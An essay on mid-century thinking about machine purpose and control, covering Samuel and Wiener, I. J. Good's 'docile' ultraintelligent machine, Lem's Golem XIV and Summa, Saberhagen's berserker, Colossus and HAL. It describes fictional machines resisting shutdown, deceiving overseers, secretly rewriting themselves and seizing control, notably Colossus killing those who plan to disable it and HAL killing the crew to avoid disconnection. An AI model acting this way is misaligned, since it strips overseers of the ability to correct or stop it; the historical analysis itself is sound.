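Arthur Samuel, the programmer whose machine had beaten him at draughts, published a refutation of Wiener in *Science* the same year. Samuel was an engineer who had joined IBM's Poughkeepsie laboratory in 1949 and wrote what the IEEE Computer Society's *Arthur Lee Samuel* describes as apparently the world's first self-learning program. He argued that a machine has no will and does only what somebody has programmed it to do.

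This argument is better than it sounds. The draughts program adjusts its weights because Samuel told it to, using a method he wrote, to win a game he chose. If it starts to hold the centre of the board, it does so only because that helps it win. Wiener imagined machines at higher and higher levels, which would revise their play, then the way they revise it, and so on. But somebody has to write the instructions for each new kind of revision, or for the process that produces it, so the machine does not acquire a wish of its own at any level. On this view, people who fear that machines will take over are mistaking a machine's complexity for a will of its own.

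Samuel (1981) made the moral side of the argument clear two decades later, in comments for an editor of Wiener's papers. He wrote that people who share Wiener's point of view do a disservice to science and civilization by blaming the computer for man's failings. If a bank's computer ruins a customer, for example, the bank can deflect blame by talking about what the computer wanted. Samuel called Wiener's later attitude an "almost paranoid obsession" and found it ironic that Wiener had died before his fears proved "largely unjustified".

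Samuel much preferred Wiener's calmer view of 1952. He quotes the line about our own stupidities and shortcomings, and adds that "the conclusion is still valid". Those words are missing from a draft dated the day before, *The Future of Automatic Machinery* (Samuel, 1981). He seems to have wanted to make clear that twenty years of faster and smaller computers had not changed his mind.

Burck (1964) said much the same to business readers in *Will the Computer Outwit Man?*, an article in *Fortune*. He wrote that a computer's conclusions are the logical consequences of the data and program fed into it. He also repeated the observation that people who sort things into classes, like the cotton buyers in Asimov's story, often do not know how they do it. Burck took this as a limit on computers, since a programmer has to spell out what he wants. Samuel's own program had already partly overcome this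 limit.

### What the draughts program shows

Samuel's 1959 paper, *Some Studies In Machine Learning Using the Game of Checkers*, describes two kinds of learning. In rote learning, the program stored positions it had met and their scores. This improved its play slowly but steadily, mostly in openings and endings. Its mid-game play lacked direction because nothing in the program favored a quick win over a slow one, and Samuel had to add that preference.

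Wiener had the other kind in mind. Samuel drew up 38 features of a position that might matter, and the program used 16 of them at a time. One copy of the program kept its weights fixed during a game while another adjusted its own. If the adjusting copy won, the fixed copy took over its weights for the next game. The program could also replace a feature that seemed useless with one from the reserve list.

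A smaller example, with two features and invented numbers, shows why this could surprise people. Suppose a piece is worth 6 and a central square is worth 1. One line of play wins a piece but gives up two central squares, so it scores 6 − 2, or 4. Another wins no pieces but gains two central squares, so it scores 2. The program takes the piece. After many games, it raises the value of a central square to 2. The first line now scores 6 − 4, or 2, and the second scores 4, so the program lets the piece go. Its opponent may think it has blundered, but the programmer could print the two weights and see the reason at once. If there were sixteen weights, and a great many possible continuations to compare, he could still print them, but he would learn much less about why the program had made a particular move.

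Samuel is right that the aim of winning at draughts, the list of features and the method of adjustment all came from him, and the program never had any other aim. But he also reports that nobody had given the program the correct weights, or even specified which features counted for a player and which against. In eight or ten hours it learned to play better than he did. He had "put in" those weights only in the logical sense that the inventor of chess put in every game played since, which would not have helped the inventor guess the next move in any of them.

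The program is evidence for Samuel's view of where its purpose came from and for Wiener's view of whether its maker could foresee what it would do. The two men can both be right, which weakens Samuel's refutation considerably. Wiener's main argument doesn't require a machine to have a will. The apprentice's broom and the bottle factory have none, and the argument still holds for machines that do exactly what their programs specify. Samuel even agreed that the danger lay in human failings, and a badly chosen purpose is surely one.

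He has a stronger case against another part of the article, where Wiener compares intelligent machines with clever Greek slaves who must often have dominated their Roman masters. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," Wiener says. But a slave has wishes that his master did not give him. Nothing in the draughts program suggests that a machine would acquire wishes of its own by getting better at its task, and Wiener offers no other evidence.

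We cannot judge from draughts how dangerous such machines are, because a game harms nobody, everyone agrees who has won, and Samuel could stop the machine whenever he liked. The program was also weaker than its reputation. In 1962 it won a single game in a publicized match against Robert Nealey. According to the University of Alberta's *Arthur Samuel's Legacy*, people exaggerated this achievement over time until many wrongly believed that computers had solved the game. Researchers then largely ignored draughts for more than 25 years.

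### Good and the docile machine

I. J. Good, a British statistician, thought that learning machines would go much further than board games. In the lecture *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), he told an IBM audience that a good enough machine could design a better one. He said an "explosion" would follow, which might lead to Utopia or to the extermination of the human race. The important thing, he said, would be to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", which is close to the wording on the chests of Underhill's humanoids.

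Three years later, in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962), he wrote that the cliché about computers doing only what they are programmed to do was becoming less convincing. His evidence was a computer's proof that the angles at the base of an isosceles triangle are equal. The proof compares a triangle AOB, in which OA = OB, with the same triangle read backwards, as BOA. The two match side for side, because OA = OB and OB = OA, so the base angles must be equal. Good thought this proof was better than the one the programmers would have found. But anyone who had done school geometry could check it in a minute, so a machine can be original without being hard to follow.

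A note at the end of the chapter is more relevant to Wiener's worry. In it, Good suggests that we tend to call a machine's decision a "judgement" when its designers and programmers do not fully understand its logic. He expects such judgements from machines trained by reinforcement, which strengthens whatever has worked. He treats this as ordinary behaviour for a clever machine and goes on to discuss when a machine should reinforce itself.

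The rest of the chapter is recklessly cheerful. Good thought the hard part was building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's latent intelligence would cost many times more, and one with the baby Newton's only slightly more again. His guess for the date was 1978. If America and Russia each built such a machine, the two might hold a summit conference by satellite and decide to merge, which could lead to world government. He wanted the United Nations to control it. The idea resembles Dubarle's machine for governing, but without Dubarle's fear of it. Good was joking in places, but he did think success was more likely than not.

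Good's best-known statement came in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1966), which many writers date to 1965. The paper defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, those could design better ones still, and the intelligence of man "would be left far behind". After building the first one, people would never have to invent anything else, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

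Good says that the intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, which is too strong. If each machine added only half as much intelligence as the one before, the gains could continue forever without their total reaching twice the first gain. In 1962 he had considered some kind of ceiling and thought it unlikely, but he did not show that there wasn't one.

The condition at the end is harder to meet than it sounds. People would learn how to control the machine by asking it, but they could rely on the answer only if the machine were already docile. A machine with some other aim might give the same answer, or a slightly different one with a flaw that nobody was clever enough to find. People would have to know the machine's purpose to tell which kind they had, yet they need its help because they cannot follow its thinking. Wiener's patient could not tell what position he was in, and Good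 is, in effect, proposing that people in a similar situation rely on the the machine they cannot read to tell them how to control it.

Asimov's Machine told Byerley that the matter admitted of no explanation. That answer would have failed Good's test, even if Susan Calvin was right that the Machine meant well.

Gizmodo points out that people who quote the passage often leave out the condition. They also tend to leave out the paper's opening sentence, in which Good wrote that the survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. Good wanted the machine built soon and thought it worth the risk he warned about.

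### What they had read

Good is the only one of these men who credits science fiction with the argument. He finds it curious that people outside science fiction so rarely mention the need for control, and adds that "it is sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". flyingpenguin's *Good 1964* reproduces the passage. He also mentions a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it does not want to lose its job. He had discussed the same difficulty in 1962 without mentioning any story, and both times his answer was to let the machine improve itself instead.

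In 1960 Wiener cites older sources: Jacobs, the *Arabian Nights* and the Victorian writer Samuel Butler, who had predicted that machines might take control of mankind. Turing had also mentioned Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) in 1951. These references don't show that either man followed *Astounding* or *Galaxy*. *Fictional Computers and Their Themes*, a survey from a college mathematics department in Ithaca, New York, traces the theme of machines turning on their makers to Butler. Its author values such stories more for their concern with the social and moral side of inventions than for their pictures of future computers. Samuel's 1981 comments mention no fiction. Burck names the sorcerer's apprentice and the science-fiction magazines as places where the fear of computers appeared.

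The public also heard about thinking machines outside science fiction magazines. *Imagining the thinking machine*, a study of *Scientific American* and the *New Scientist* from 1950 to 1975, finds that researchers themselves promoted the idea in articles for general readers. It also finds that their critics helped keep the idea alive, because controversy attracts attention whichever side is right.

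Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research in the United States, owed the clearest debt to a magazine story. *Echoes of myth and magic in the language of Artificial Intelligence* quotes him as saying that after Asimov's robot story "Runaround" appeared in *Astounding* in March 1942, he "never stopped thinking about how minds might work". He said this fifty years later, in an article celebrating Asimov, so he may have overstated the story's influence. Minsky and Good both later advised the makers of *2001*.

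## Stanisław Lem's machines without a human purpose, 1959 to 1981

Wiener allowed that people might come to understand any machine they built, given enough time. But over some twenty years the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem, who cited both Wiener and Ashby, described machines that people could not understand however long they studied them. In one book nobody had given the machine a purpose, and in another a listener would die before the machine's explanation ended.

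### The factory on Eden

In *Eden*, serialised in a Polish newspaper in 1958 and published as a book in 1959, six men crash on an unknown planet. Early in their exploration they find an unattended automatic factory. Its machines turn raw material into finished objects, then destroy the objects and reuse the material.

The men can watch the whole cycle, so the factory is more like the iron tool in the dead relative's shed than like Ashby's sealed box. Drawing on what they know of factories at home, they guess that the plant has broken down at the point where it should deliver its goods, or that its owners have left it running. Both guesses assume that somebody wanted the objects and that melting them is a mistake. But a faulty factory and a working one with a strange purpose could look the same from the factory floor, and the men return to their ship without learning what the factory is for.

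They have no more success understanding the inhabitants, large creatures they call doublers. When one follows them home and will not communicate, some of the crew decide it must be mentally disabled. Near the end another doubler, an astronomer, talks to them through a translating computer. He describes a government that officially does not exist and rules by controlling what each group knows. It once tried to improve the species through a huge genetic experiment, which failed. It now denies both the experiment and the factories that served it, and anyone who knows about them disappears.

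This makes it likely that somebody once knew what such places were for and that the state suppressed the knowledge, which readers in communist Poland could easily imagine. *Eden* is therefore not Lem's purest example of a machine whose purpose humans cannot read. Lem later thought the novel rather unsuccessful, with schematic characters and a flat world.

### A swarm nobody designed

In *The Invincible* (1964), the machines' makers never appear. A heavily armed starship lands on the planet Regis III to find out what happened to its sister ship, whose crew died after losing their memories so completely that they behaved like infants. The cause is a swarm of tiny metal machines. Each is harmless alone, but when disturbed they join into clouds whose magnetic fields can wipe a human or electronic brain.

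Nobody can find a commander behind the clouds. A biologist named Lauda proposes that a ship from another civilization landed on the planet long ago and its crew died, but some of its machines could repair and copy themselves. They competed for energy and materials. The large, clever ones needed too much of both, while the small ones needed little and could combine when attacked. Over millions of years the small ones won. The men had mistaken the remains of a losing line of machines for a ruined city.

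If Lauda is right, the swarm has no purpose to discover, though further study could fill in its history. A biologist can explain what the magnetic field does for the swarm, just as he can say that an eye is for seeing, but nobody wanted the swarm to exist and it has no task to finish. The first builders presumably had jobs for their machines, but selection kept the machines that lasted, whether or not they still did those jobs.

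Lauda cannot prove any of this, since a weapon left to guard the planet might behave in much the same way. The better evidence for his account is the wreckage of failed types, which a weapon's designer would have had little reason to leave behind.

The commander, Horpach, sends out the ship's most powerful machine, the Cyclops, which carries an antimatter weapon. The swarm ruins its electronic brain, and the men have to destroy it when it returns and attacks them. Horpach's deputy, Rohan, then searches alone on foot for four missing men. He watches a cloud form above him and returns convinced that people should leave the planet alone. The ship withdraws without trying to exterminate the swarm. This is sensible on Lauda's theory, since the swarm had no malice toward the dead men and revenge on it would be like revenge on a storm.

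The American writer Algis Budrys had already imagined a deadly object that people could learn to get through without finding out what it was for. In *Rogue Moon* (1960), a huge alien structure on the Moon kills anyone who makes a wrong move inside it. A scientist named Hawks uses a matter transmitter to create one copy of a man on the Moon and another on Earth, who shares the first one's sensations. When the man on the Moon dies, the man on Earth remembers dying, and most volunteers go mad. Al Barker, a daredevil, stays sane and goes back repeatedly, getting a little further before each death. The rules he discovers are exact but seem arbitrary. A man may die for raising a hand or for kneeling in the wrong direction. Barker eventually gets out on the far side with as good a record of the structure's behavior as Ashby could have asked for, but nobody knows who made it or why. Hawks suggests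 that the structure may be like a discarded tomato can, and the people exploring it like a beetle inside.

### Regulators that nobody can explain

A man can get through Budrys's structure by knowing only which moves are fatal, and Lem thought whole societies might settle for this kind of knowledge. His argument in *Summa Technologiae*, a 1964 treatise on the future of technology, begins with the hammer, the arrow and the bow, whose users understood how they worked. In an industrial country nobody understands every device, but somebody understands each one, so society as a whole still has the knowledge. Lem expected cybernetics to produce devices that nobody understood.

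Lem's argument starts from the claim that only a very complex regulator can cope with a very complex system, such as an economy. Ashby had proposed an "intelligence amplifier", which would do for thinking what a crane does for lifting. Lem argues that an engineer cannot write a complete plan of action for a machine cleverer than himself, because the plan would limit the machine's intelligence, so he would have to build it without one.

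In one of Lem's examples, experimenters put powdered iron into an aquarium of ciliates, single-celled animals that swallowed it with their food. A magnet outside the tank could then influence how they swam. Together the ciliates formed a device with an input and an output, although nobody could have drawn a plan of even one of them. Similarly, a man can jump over a ditch without being able to write down the mathematics of jumping.

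Problems begin when a box of this kind has to run something. Stafford Beer, a British pioneer of management cybernetics, had proposed a steel mill whose "brain" would reorganise production whenever prices, supplies or demand changed. A board of owners would make the general decisions, but Lem thought the box's decisions would still raise moral questions, since it might dismiss workers or cut their pay to improve efficiency. If it had a chance to bankrupt a competitor, it could refer the matter to a manager, but then it would no longer be regulating itself. If it went ahead, it might damage the whole country's economy by doing its job too well. Asking the box about the consequences would not help, because it cannot report them.

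One remedy would be a larger box to make the others obey labour law and compete fairly. Lem supposes that the larger box forecasts a fall in living standards because the population is growing too fast. It also has data on a harmless chemical that would leave women able to conceive on only a few days a year, instead of more than a hundred. The box could add this chemical to the water supply, but only in secret, because people would otherwise drink from wells and rivers. So its makers require it to publish its plans and give a human committee the power to stop them, and the committee stops the plan to add the chemical.

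The box keeps looking for ways to hold living standards steady. It finds that births fall where people take a certain medicine against tooth decay. The medicine causes a genetic mutation that affects fertility only when combined with a second mutation, caused by a medicine against baldness. The box has no information about genes, but it reports the correlation, as its rules require. The committee tests the tooth medicine on animals that have not been given the baldness medicine and finds no effect on fertility. The box then encourages people to use the tooth medicine, and the birth rate falls.

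Everyone in this example has followed the rules. Even a committee that knew to look for pairs of medicines would have 499,500 pairs to check for a thousand medicines. In "The Evitable Conflict", if Susan Calvin is right, Asimov's Machine knows why the steel figures are wrong and will not say. Lem's box has no such explanation to withhold, and could report only that births and tooth medicine go together.

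Lem is not quite consistent about whether anyone could understand the box. He first says that nobody will know how it works, mainly because nobody will need to, and a few pages later that nobody can know. The first claim is easier to believe, and it is enough for his argument, because even if a committee could understand the box after ten years of study, that would be little help with a decision due this month.

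Lem thought people would lose their say in what kind of society they lived in. A part of a machine needs only the information that lets it do its work, but people want to know about the whole system. Their goals also change, so a regulator that suited them at first may later work against them. After a hundred years, he suggests, a side effect of prosperity might turn out to be a short tail on every sixth child. Another might be a less intelligent population, because clever people are harder to regulate.

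Lem accepted using the boxes for limited tasks and to help researchers model societies, but he thought decisions "should always remain in human hands". However, he wanted the models for questions too complex for people to answer unaided, so the people making the decisions might have no independent way to check a model's advice.

### The strategist that lost interest in war

The *Summa* dismisses the idea that thinking machines will revolt as a medieval myth restated in technical terms. Nine years later, in *Imaginary Magnitude*, a collection of introductions to imaginary books, Lem described a machine that disobeys its makers and then mostly wants to talk about philosophy. He completed this piece, *Golem XIV*, in 1981. It is presented as a book from 2047, with a foreword by the MIT scientist Irving Creve, a sour introduction by a retired general, two lectures by the machine and an afterword.

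According to Creve, the Pentagon wanted a computer that could plan American strategy better than any general. It had to be able to improve itself, so its builders could not fix its whole program in advance. They built loyalty to the national interest and obedience to the President into its structure, like an instinct, because a man can change his opinions but cannot will away his sexual urge. The government ridiculed a professor named Eldon Patch for warning that a sufficiently advanced machine might question any value its makers had instilled, and find a way round those it could not oppose directly.

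Golem XII then refused to work with a general after assessing his intelligence. Golem XIV announced its "total disinterest" in Pentagon doctrine and in America's position in the world, and did not change its mind even when threatened with dismantling. Supermaster, a machine built for the Army, told a congressional hearing that geopolitical problems were nothing compared with questions about the nature of being. The country had spent $276 billion on these machines, whose interests were philosophical rather than military.

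Creve explains that the machines had outgrown military matters. One witness says that the highest intelligence cannot be the humblest slave, which is almost what Wiener said about Greek slaves in Rome. Arthur Samuel's objection, that a machine does not acquire a will by getting better at its task, is weaker here because Golem rewrites itself, and it did so without telling anyone. When Congress asked about this, Golem replied that Daedalus had not told King Minos about certain properties of feathers and wax.

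But being able to change a value does not give a machine a reason to change it. One might expect a machine that really wanted American supremacy to use its new intelligence to pursue and protect that aim. Creve's history does not explain why Golem stopped wanting it.

### A sentence that takes 135 years

Golem opens its first lecture at MIT by telling its audience that they came down from the trees so recently that they still need things they can touch. By the last lecture, it has said that it cannot convey its own view of the world and will have to work through theirs. It considers knowledge worthless if it arrives too early. Richard Popp, Creve's former colleague, gives the example in his afterword of alchemists, who could not have built an atomic bomb even if someone had given them quantum mechanics.

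A mock encyclopedia elsewhere in the collection explains why a better translator would not solve the problem. Languages develop by shrinking long descriptions into single words, as English did with "drive-in". Golem's language has taken this so far that one of its sentences would take about 135 years to say in a human language. Nobody could summarise the sentence without first understanding it. Golem has found eighteen higher levels of language within its reach and calculated that there are five more it cannot enter.

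The scientists can't learn much by watching Golem either. Lights in the conference room show how much power it is using and how much of it is taking part, usually between a hundredth and a tenth. But according to the instructions for visitors, a low reading does not indicate the quality of its remarks. Creve's team also tried to work out how Golem chose its guests. Their first explanation, that it was excluding people from the humanities, failed, and Golem refuses to name its criteria. Golem, however, can predict its visitors' thoughts and words some way ahead.

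Creve thinks he shares one trait with Golem, curiosity. If he is right, people can recognise Golem's broadest aim, though they cannot tell what it is curious about or why it does any particular thing.

### Why Honest Annie is silent

Honest Annie (short for "annihilator"), the still more powerful machine that the Pentagon ordered next, lacks even that. It received a normal education for nine months and then stopped responding to anything. The authorities suspected its builders of sabotage. Golem made some sort of wordless contact with it and was rather disappointed with the result. Some of Creve's colleagues believe that man, Golem and Annie stand at three rising levels of intellect, but Creve will not commit himself.

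Lem never explains Annie's silence. Popp guesses that Annie does not speak to people because it has no interest in them. He bases this partly on the misfortunes of the Hussites, a terrorist group that had been plotting against the machines. He thinks Annie foiled them the way a man at his desk deals with flies, chasing them away, swatting them if they keep coming back, and not asking why they crawl over his papers. Popp admits that his evidence is circumstantial.

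A few hours after its last lecture, Golem stops communicating too. Popp believes that both machines have moved on to a stage of development impossible on Earth. The press prefers the theory that such a powerful mind wears out quickly, and that Golem was already deranged when it gave the lecture. Popp despises this theory, but an investigator could not use the log to decide between the two explanations, because either way it would contain many questions and no answers. Popp bases his belief instead on having known Golem well, in a way he cannot put into words.

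### Literary effect or forecast

A sceptic could say that a wholly alien mind is a literary effect and that we can learn nothing from it about real machines. Any novelist can make a character unfathomable by declining to explain it, and Annie's silence took Lem very little effort. Golem has the opposite weakness, because it speaks and Lem had to write every word. Readers must therefore take its superiority on trust from Creve and Popp.

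*Lem's opinion*, a comment on Lem's official website, partly supports the sceptic. Lem says that many of Golem's views on the accidental creation of man are his own, expressed with more emphasis and pathos, but he disagrees with Golem that human emotions are redundant. He also says that writing the lecture led him to conclude that a brain can exist apart from a personality. People can dispute this claim about minds without reference to the story. The claim also matters for reading a machine's purpose, because we guess what other people want largely by knowing what people are like.

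Critics and admirers differ about how literally to take Lem. The introduction to the English *Summa*, in the series *Electronic Mediations*, calls his novels "complex philosophical parables", which do not have to come true. The *Summa Technologiae* page on his official site, Lem.pl, praises how much he got right, including virtual reality and nanotechnology. Predicting these inventions does not show that he was right about unreadable minds.

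The *Summa* offers a better answer to the sceptic, because the box in its fertility example finds correlations and acts on them without having an alien mind. Lem conceded that the example was crude but thought the recent thalidomide affair showed it was not far-fetched. Doctors had prescribed thalidomide as a sedative, and thousands of children were born with malformed limbs before anyone established the connection.

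## War machines, Colossus and HAL, 1963 to 1970

Doctors took about four years to connect thalidomide with birth defects, whereas the American officers watching for Soviet missiles in 1960 expected about fifteen minutes' warning of an attack. On 5 October that year, a new radar station at Thule, in Greenland, reported an attack with near certainty. Its beams were bouncing off the Moon rising over Norway. Officers at headquarters in Colorado doubted the report, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York at the United Nations.

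Writers of the 1960s imagined defence systems that people could not check, because they had no time to think and knew nothing the machine did not. Missiles and computers kept getting faster, and a system kept secret from spies is also secret from most of the people it protects. In Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), the Soviet Union builds a machine that will destroy life on Earth if anyone attacks, and that nobody can switch off. It is meant to deter attacks, but it can't, because the Soviet leaders have not yet told anyone about it.

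### A berserker's next move

*Without a Thought* (Saberhagen, 1963) describes a war machine whose purpose humans know. It is a fortress nearly as wide as New Jersey, with nothing alive on board, left over from a war between unknown interstellar empires. Its long-dead masters ordered it to destroy all life, and people call it a berserker. The story first appeared as "Fortress Ship" in the January 1963 issue of *If*, according to Telltale Books' *Fortress Ship*.

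The machine's builders are gone, but nobody in the story wonders what it is for. In two days it can turn a planet's surface into a cloud of dust and steam a hundred miles deep, and it has already done this once. People cannot work out its next move, though. They believe that the decay of atoms in a block of radioactive material determines its plan of battle, so that no opponent could predict the plan even in theory. The narrator reports this only as what men thought.

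Defenders can know a machine's goal completely and still be unable to predict what it will do. Suppose a berserker can attack either of two planets, and the defenders can guard only one. If it alternates, they will soon learn to guard the right planet every time. If it tosses a coin, they will guess right half the time, and neither watching more attacks nor reading its instructions will improve their guesses.

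Now suppose three billion people live on one planet and one billion on the other. The berserker's best plan is to attack the larger planet only a quarter of the time. If the defenders guard the larger planet, they lose one billion people in three attacks out of four, an average of 750 million per attack. If they guard the smaller one, they lose three billion in one attack out of four, the same average, so they gain nothing by switching. But anyone who only counted the attacks would conclude that the berserker preferred the smaller planet. Random tactics can therefore hide a goal from people who don't already know it.

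Saberhagen's characters do know it, and this helps them a great deal. The berserker has a beam that stops any brain or computer from planning for up to two hours at a time. Del Murray, alone in a small fighter, has trained an animal named Newton to move the controls while the beam is on. The beam works, but the berserker does not attack. Perhaps Newton has fooled it, or perhaps an attack would have been too predictable.

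The berserker then invites Murray to play a simplified version of checkers by radio. The invitation astonishes the officers on the other human ship, but their Commander works out the reason in three seconds. The berserker cannot tell whether its beam is working, so it wants to use the game to test Murray's mind while it adjusts the power, and it will attack as soon as it is sure the beam works. The Commander could not have predicted the game, but he can explain it because he knows what the machine wants. Wheat has no such knowledge to help him explain the tower.

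The berserker is now in the position of Ashby's engineer with the sealed box. Murray takes a couple of hundred small boxes and pastes a position from the game on each, with an arrow of a different colour for every possible move. He puts six beads of each arrow's colour inside. Newton finds the box that matches the board, draws a bead without looking and makes the move of that colour. If he loses the game, he throws away the beads he used. In a box with three possible moves, a bad move starts with six of the eighteen beads, and after six losses in which he played it, Newton can no longer draw it.

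The boxes lose the first four games, then draw one, and eventually play perfectly. The berserker turns up its beam but never becomes sure enough to attack. It fails because, as Ashby explained, different mechanisms can produce the same record. In 1961 the British researcher Donald Michie had built a real set of matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses in the same way.

Dark Worlds Quarterly considers this a puzzle story and a very minor piece in the series. It prefers "Goodlife", published that December, about a man whom a berserker has kept alive. That is probably a fair judgment of the stories as fiction, but the puzzle is the best illustration in these stories of the difference between methods humans cannot predict and a purpose they cannot read.

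### What Colossus sends to Guardian

D. F. Jones, who may have been a wartime commander in the Royal Navy (*Jones, D F*, The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction), published the novel *Colossus* in 1966. Its title character is a computer that controls the defence of the United States and its allies. Its builders have sealed it so well that "no human being can touch Colossus" (quoted in Kirkus Reviews). Sealing it is a reasonable precaution, like Sledge's decision to lock the Prime Directive, because an enemy agent might be able to reach any switch that a general could.

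The film version, *Colossus: The Forbin Project* (1970), shows in detail how the designers lose track of what their machine is doing. Fehlinger (2001), in *Colossus and the Singularity*, transcribes much of the dialogue. Charles Forbin, the chief designer, tells the press that Colossus cannot initiate new thought. Soon after he activates it, Colossus announces that there is another system. The Soviet Union has built a similar computer, Guardian, without the President or the CIA knowing. Forbin suspects a fault or a prank, and the President suspects a spy.

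Forbin orders a diagnostic program that should take more than 1,100 seconds, but it finishes in 6.45. Colossus then orders its staff to connect it to Guardian. They ignore the order, and after half an hour without trouble they laugh with relief at still being in charge.

In his report to the President, Forbin mentions in passing that the part of Colossus that imitates human learning is not working as expected. He has no complaints as long as Colossus keeps to its assigned problems. He recommends linking it to the Soviet machine, because the Americans could learn a lot about that machine from the connection. When the President asks what he means by saying that Colossus "wants" something, Forbin says it has found a system like itself and wants to know more. He is only guessing at the machine's purpose, but they make the connection on the basis of that guess.

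The exchange begins with the multiplication table, about 27 minutes into *Colossus* by Polster and Ross's count. Forbin's colleague Cleo Markham suggests that Colossus is looking for common ground with Guardian. The head of the CIA telephones to ask if this is a joke, and Forbin replies that multiplication isn't classified. At this point anyone can follow what the machine is sending, and the humans see no reason to stop it.

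Colossus reaches calculus in less than an hour. Fisher, a programmer, finds the work sound, but Forbin notices that it differs from the calculus they know. Another programmer compares it to five years at Caltech in fifteen seconds, and one of the group worries that the system is going so fast it might break down.

Forbin then asks for a printout of what Colossus is transmitting, but he can't follow it. Fisher says it is beyond the knowledge of any human being. Forbin disagrees, because they can analyse the whole printout in detail later. He soon tells the President about a new statement on gravitation and a confirmation of Eddington's theory of the expanding universe. When the President asks what the machines are up to, Forbin says he doesn't know, but that it's quite incredible. According to an online essay on the film, *Colossus*, the two computers eventually develop an "intersystem language"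 that only they understand.

Wiener's point about speed applies to Forbin's answer to Fisher. If we take the joke about Caltech literally, an hour of the exchange would take a student 1,200 years. The scientists have a complete log, but they are still reading the first pages while the machines carry on. They can confirm that the calculus is correct, but they cannot learn from it what the two machines intend to do together.

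The President and the Soviet Premier decide to cut the link, against the advice of Forbin and his Soviet counterpart, Kuprin. RetroZap's *Colossus* attributes the President's decision to fear that the machine may be passing on American secrets, while another review, also called *Colossus*, says the link is cut because the conversation is no longer intelligible. Both could be true, since nobody can check an unreadable conversation for secrets.

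Colossus responds by launching a missile at the Soviet Union, and Guardian launches one at the United States. The leaders restore the link slightly too late. Colossus intercepts the missile heading for the United States, but the other destroys a Soviet oil refinery and the town around it. The humans can still cut the link after this, but they would risk more launches.

### Taking Colossus at its word

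Fehlinger points out that Colossus kills only after people have provoked it. Agents shoot Kuprin on its orders after he and Forbin meet in Rome to plan how to shut the machines down. Fisher and another programmer, Johnson, die after they try to overload it. Fehlinger finds Colossus sympathetic, if somewhat appalling, and thinks its final intentions towards people seem benevolent, if we can take it at its word.

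The pattern is real, and knowing it would help anyone who wanted to stay alive. But it shows only that Colossus protects itself, as a machine with almost any long-term aim would. It is also weak evidence of how Colossus will behave once nobody can threaten it.

Talking to Colossus doesn't help Forbin understand its purposes much either. It watches him constantly, and he finds it charming. When he undresses in front of its cameras and asks if it is satisfied now that he is as naked as the day he was born, it replies, "You were not born with a watch." Later, during a game of chess, it tells him about the executions of Fisher and Johnson.

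Near the end, Colossus sends out drawings for a huge plant on Crete, which will take five and a half years to build and require half a million people to leave the island. Forbin asks what kind of system it is, and Colossus tells him to wait for a broadcast on Friday. In the broadcast, Colossus says that its makers built it to prevent war and that it has done so. It says that people will live only if they obey it, and promises to end famine and disease and to solve the mysteries of the universe for the betterment of man.

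Like the humanoids, Colossus has a known founding rule, but its makers failed to foresee how it would apply the rule. Its wider promises are harder to judge because nobody who hears the broadcast can compare it with what Colossus and Guardian said to each other in private.

### HAL in the film

The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's entry *Colossus the Forbin Project* contrasts Colossus, which it calls emotionless and arrogant, with "the neurotic HAL" of *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968). Kubrick directed the film and wrote it with the British novelist Arthur C. Clarke, who wrote a novel of the same name alongside it. In the film, the HAL 9000 computer runs the spaceship *Discovery* on its way to Jupiter. Crew members David Bowman and Frank Poole are awake, and three others are in hibernation.

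HAL tells a television interviewer that no 9000 computer has ever made a mistake. Later, it asks Bowman if he has had second thoughts about the mission, and mentions rumours about something dug up on the Moon. Bowman guesses that it is preparing its psychology report on the crew. HAL agrees, and a moment later reports that a part of the ship's antenna will fail within 72 hours. The men bring the part inside and find nothing wrong with it. Mission Control says that an identical computer on Earth thinks HAL is mistaken. HAL blames human error, and suggests putting the part back and waiting for it to fail.

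This is a good experiment, and the men agree to it. They shut themselves in a small pod where HAL can't hear them and decide they will have to disconnect HAL if the part turns out to be sound. HAL reads their lips. It kills Poole while he is outside to replace the part, kills the three sleeping men, and refuses to let Bowman back into the ship. Bowman gets in through an emergency airlock and disconnects HAL block by block. In a recorded message that then plays, an official explains that men have found a slab buried on the Moon which sent a signal towards Jupiter, and that until now only HAL, of all those on board, has known this.

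The film contains clues to HAL's motive but no explanation. Perhaps HAL made an honest mistake about the antenna and killed to save itself from disconnection. But if it was sure that the part would fail, it could have let Poole reinstall it, and the failure would have proved HAL right. Perhaps it invented the fault to break off contact with Earth. Keeping the mission's purpose secret may also have troubled it, since it asks Bowman about the rumours just before it reports the fault. HAL later tells Bowman that the mission is too important for him to jeopardise, which it might say out of either loyalty or fear.

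Kubrick's own explanation, which he gave in an interview with the critic Joseph Gelmis, was that HAL had an emotional crisis because it could not accept evidence that it was fallible. He left this out of the film, where the audience sees a red light and hears a calm voice.

Speed has little to do with what goes wrong on *Discovery*, because the men have days to think about the antenna and use them sensibly. But they don't know what HAL knows, and by the time of the television interview a message takes seven minutes to reach Earth.

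### Clarke's explanation

In a short chapter of his novel, Clarke explains what is wrong with HAL. The mission's planners have told it the true purpose of the voyage and ordered it to hide this from Bowman and Poole. HAL cannot make a deliberate error, and even hiding the truth makes it feel something like guilt. Under the strain it begins to make mistakes, which centre on the radio link with Earth because its controllers use that link to monitor its performance. When they threaten to disconnect it, HAL believes it will die, because it has never slept and doesn't know that it could wake up again.

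Someone who has seen only the film learns that a computer's perfect record and pleasant voice don't show what it will do next, and that people should keep a way to turn it off. Clarke warns more specifically that people should not order a machine to deceive the crew who depend on it, and he blames the officials. This is consistent with the view of Arthur Samuel, who disliked hearing people blame computers for man's failings.

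Clarke's version also makes HAL's behaviour much easier to understand. Bowman might have worked out what was wrong if officials had not kept the order secret from him. A change of policy could prevent a similar case, but someone who had seen only the film could not say which policy to change.

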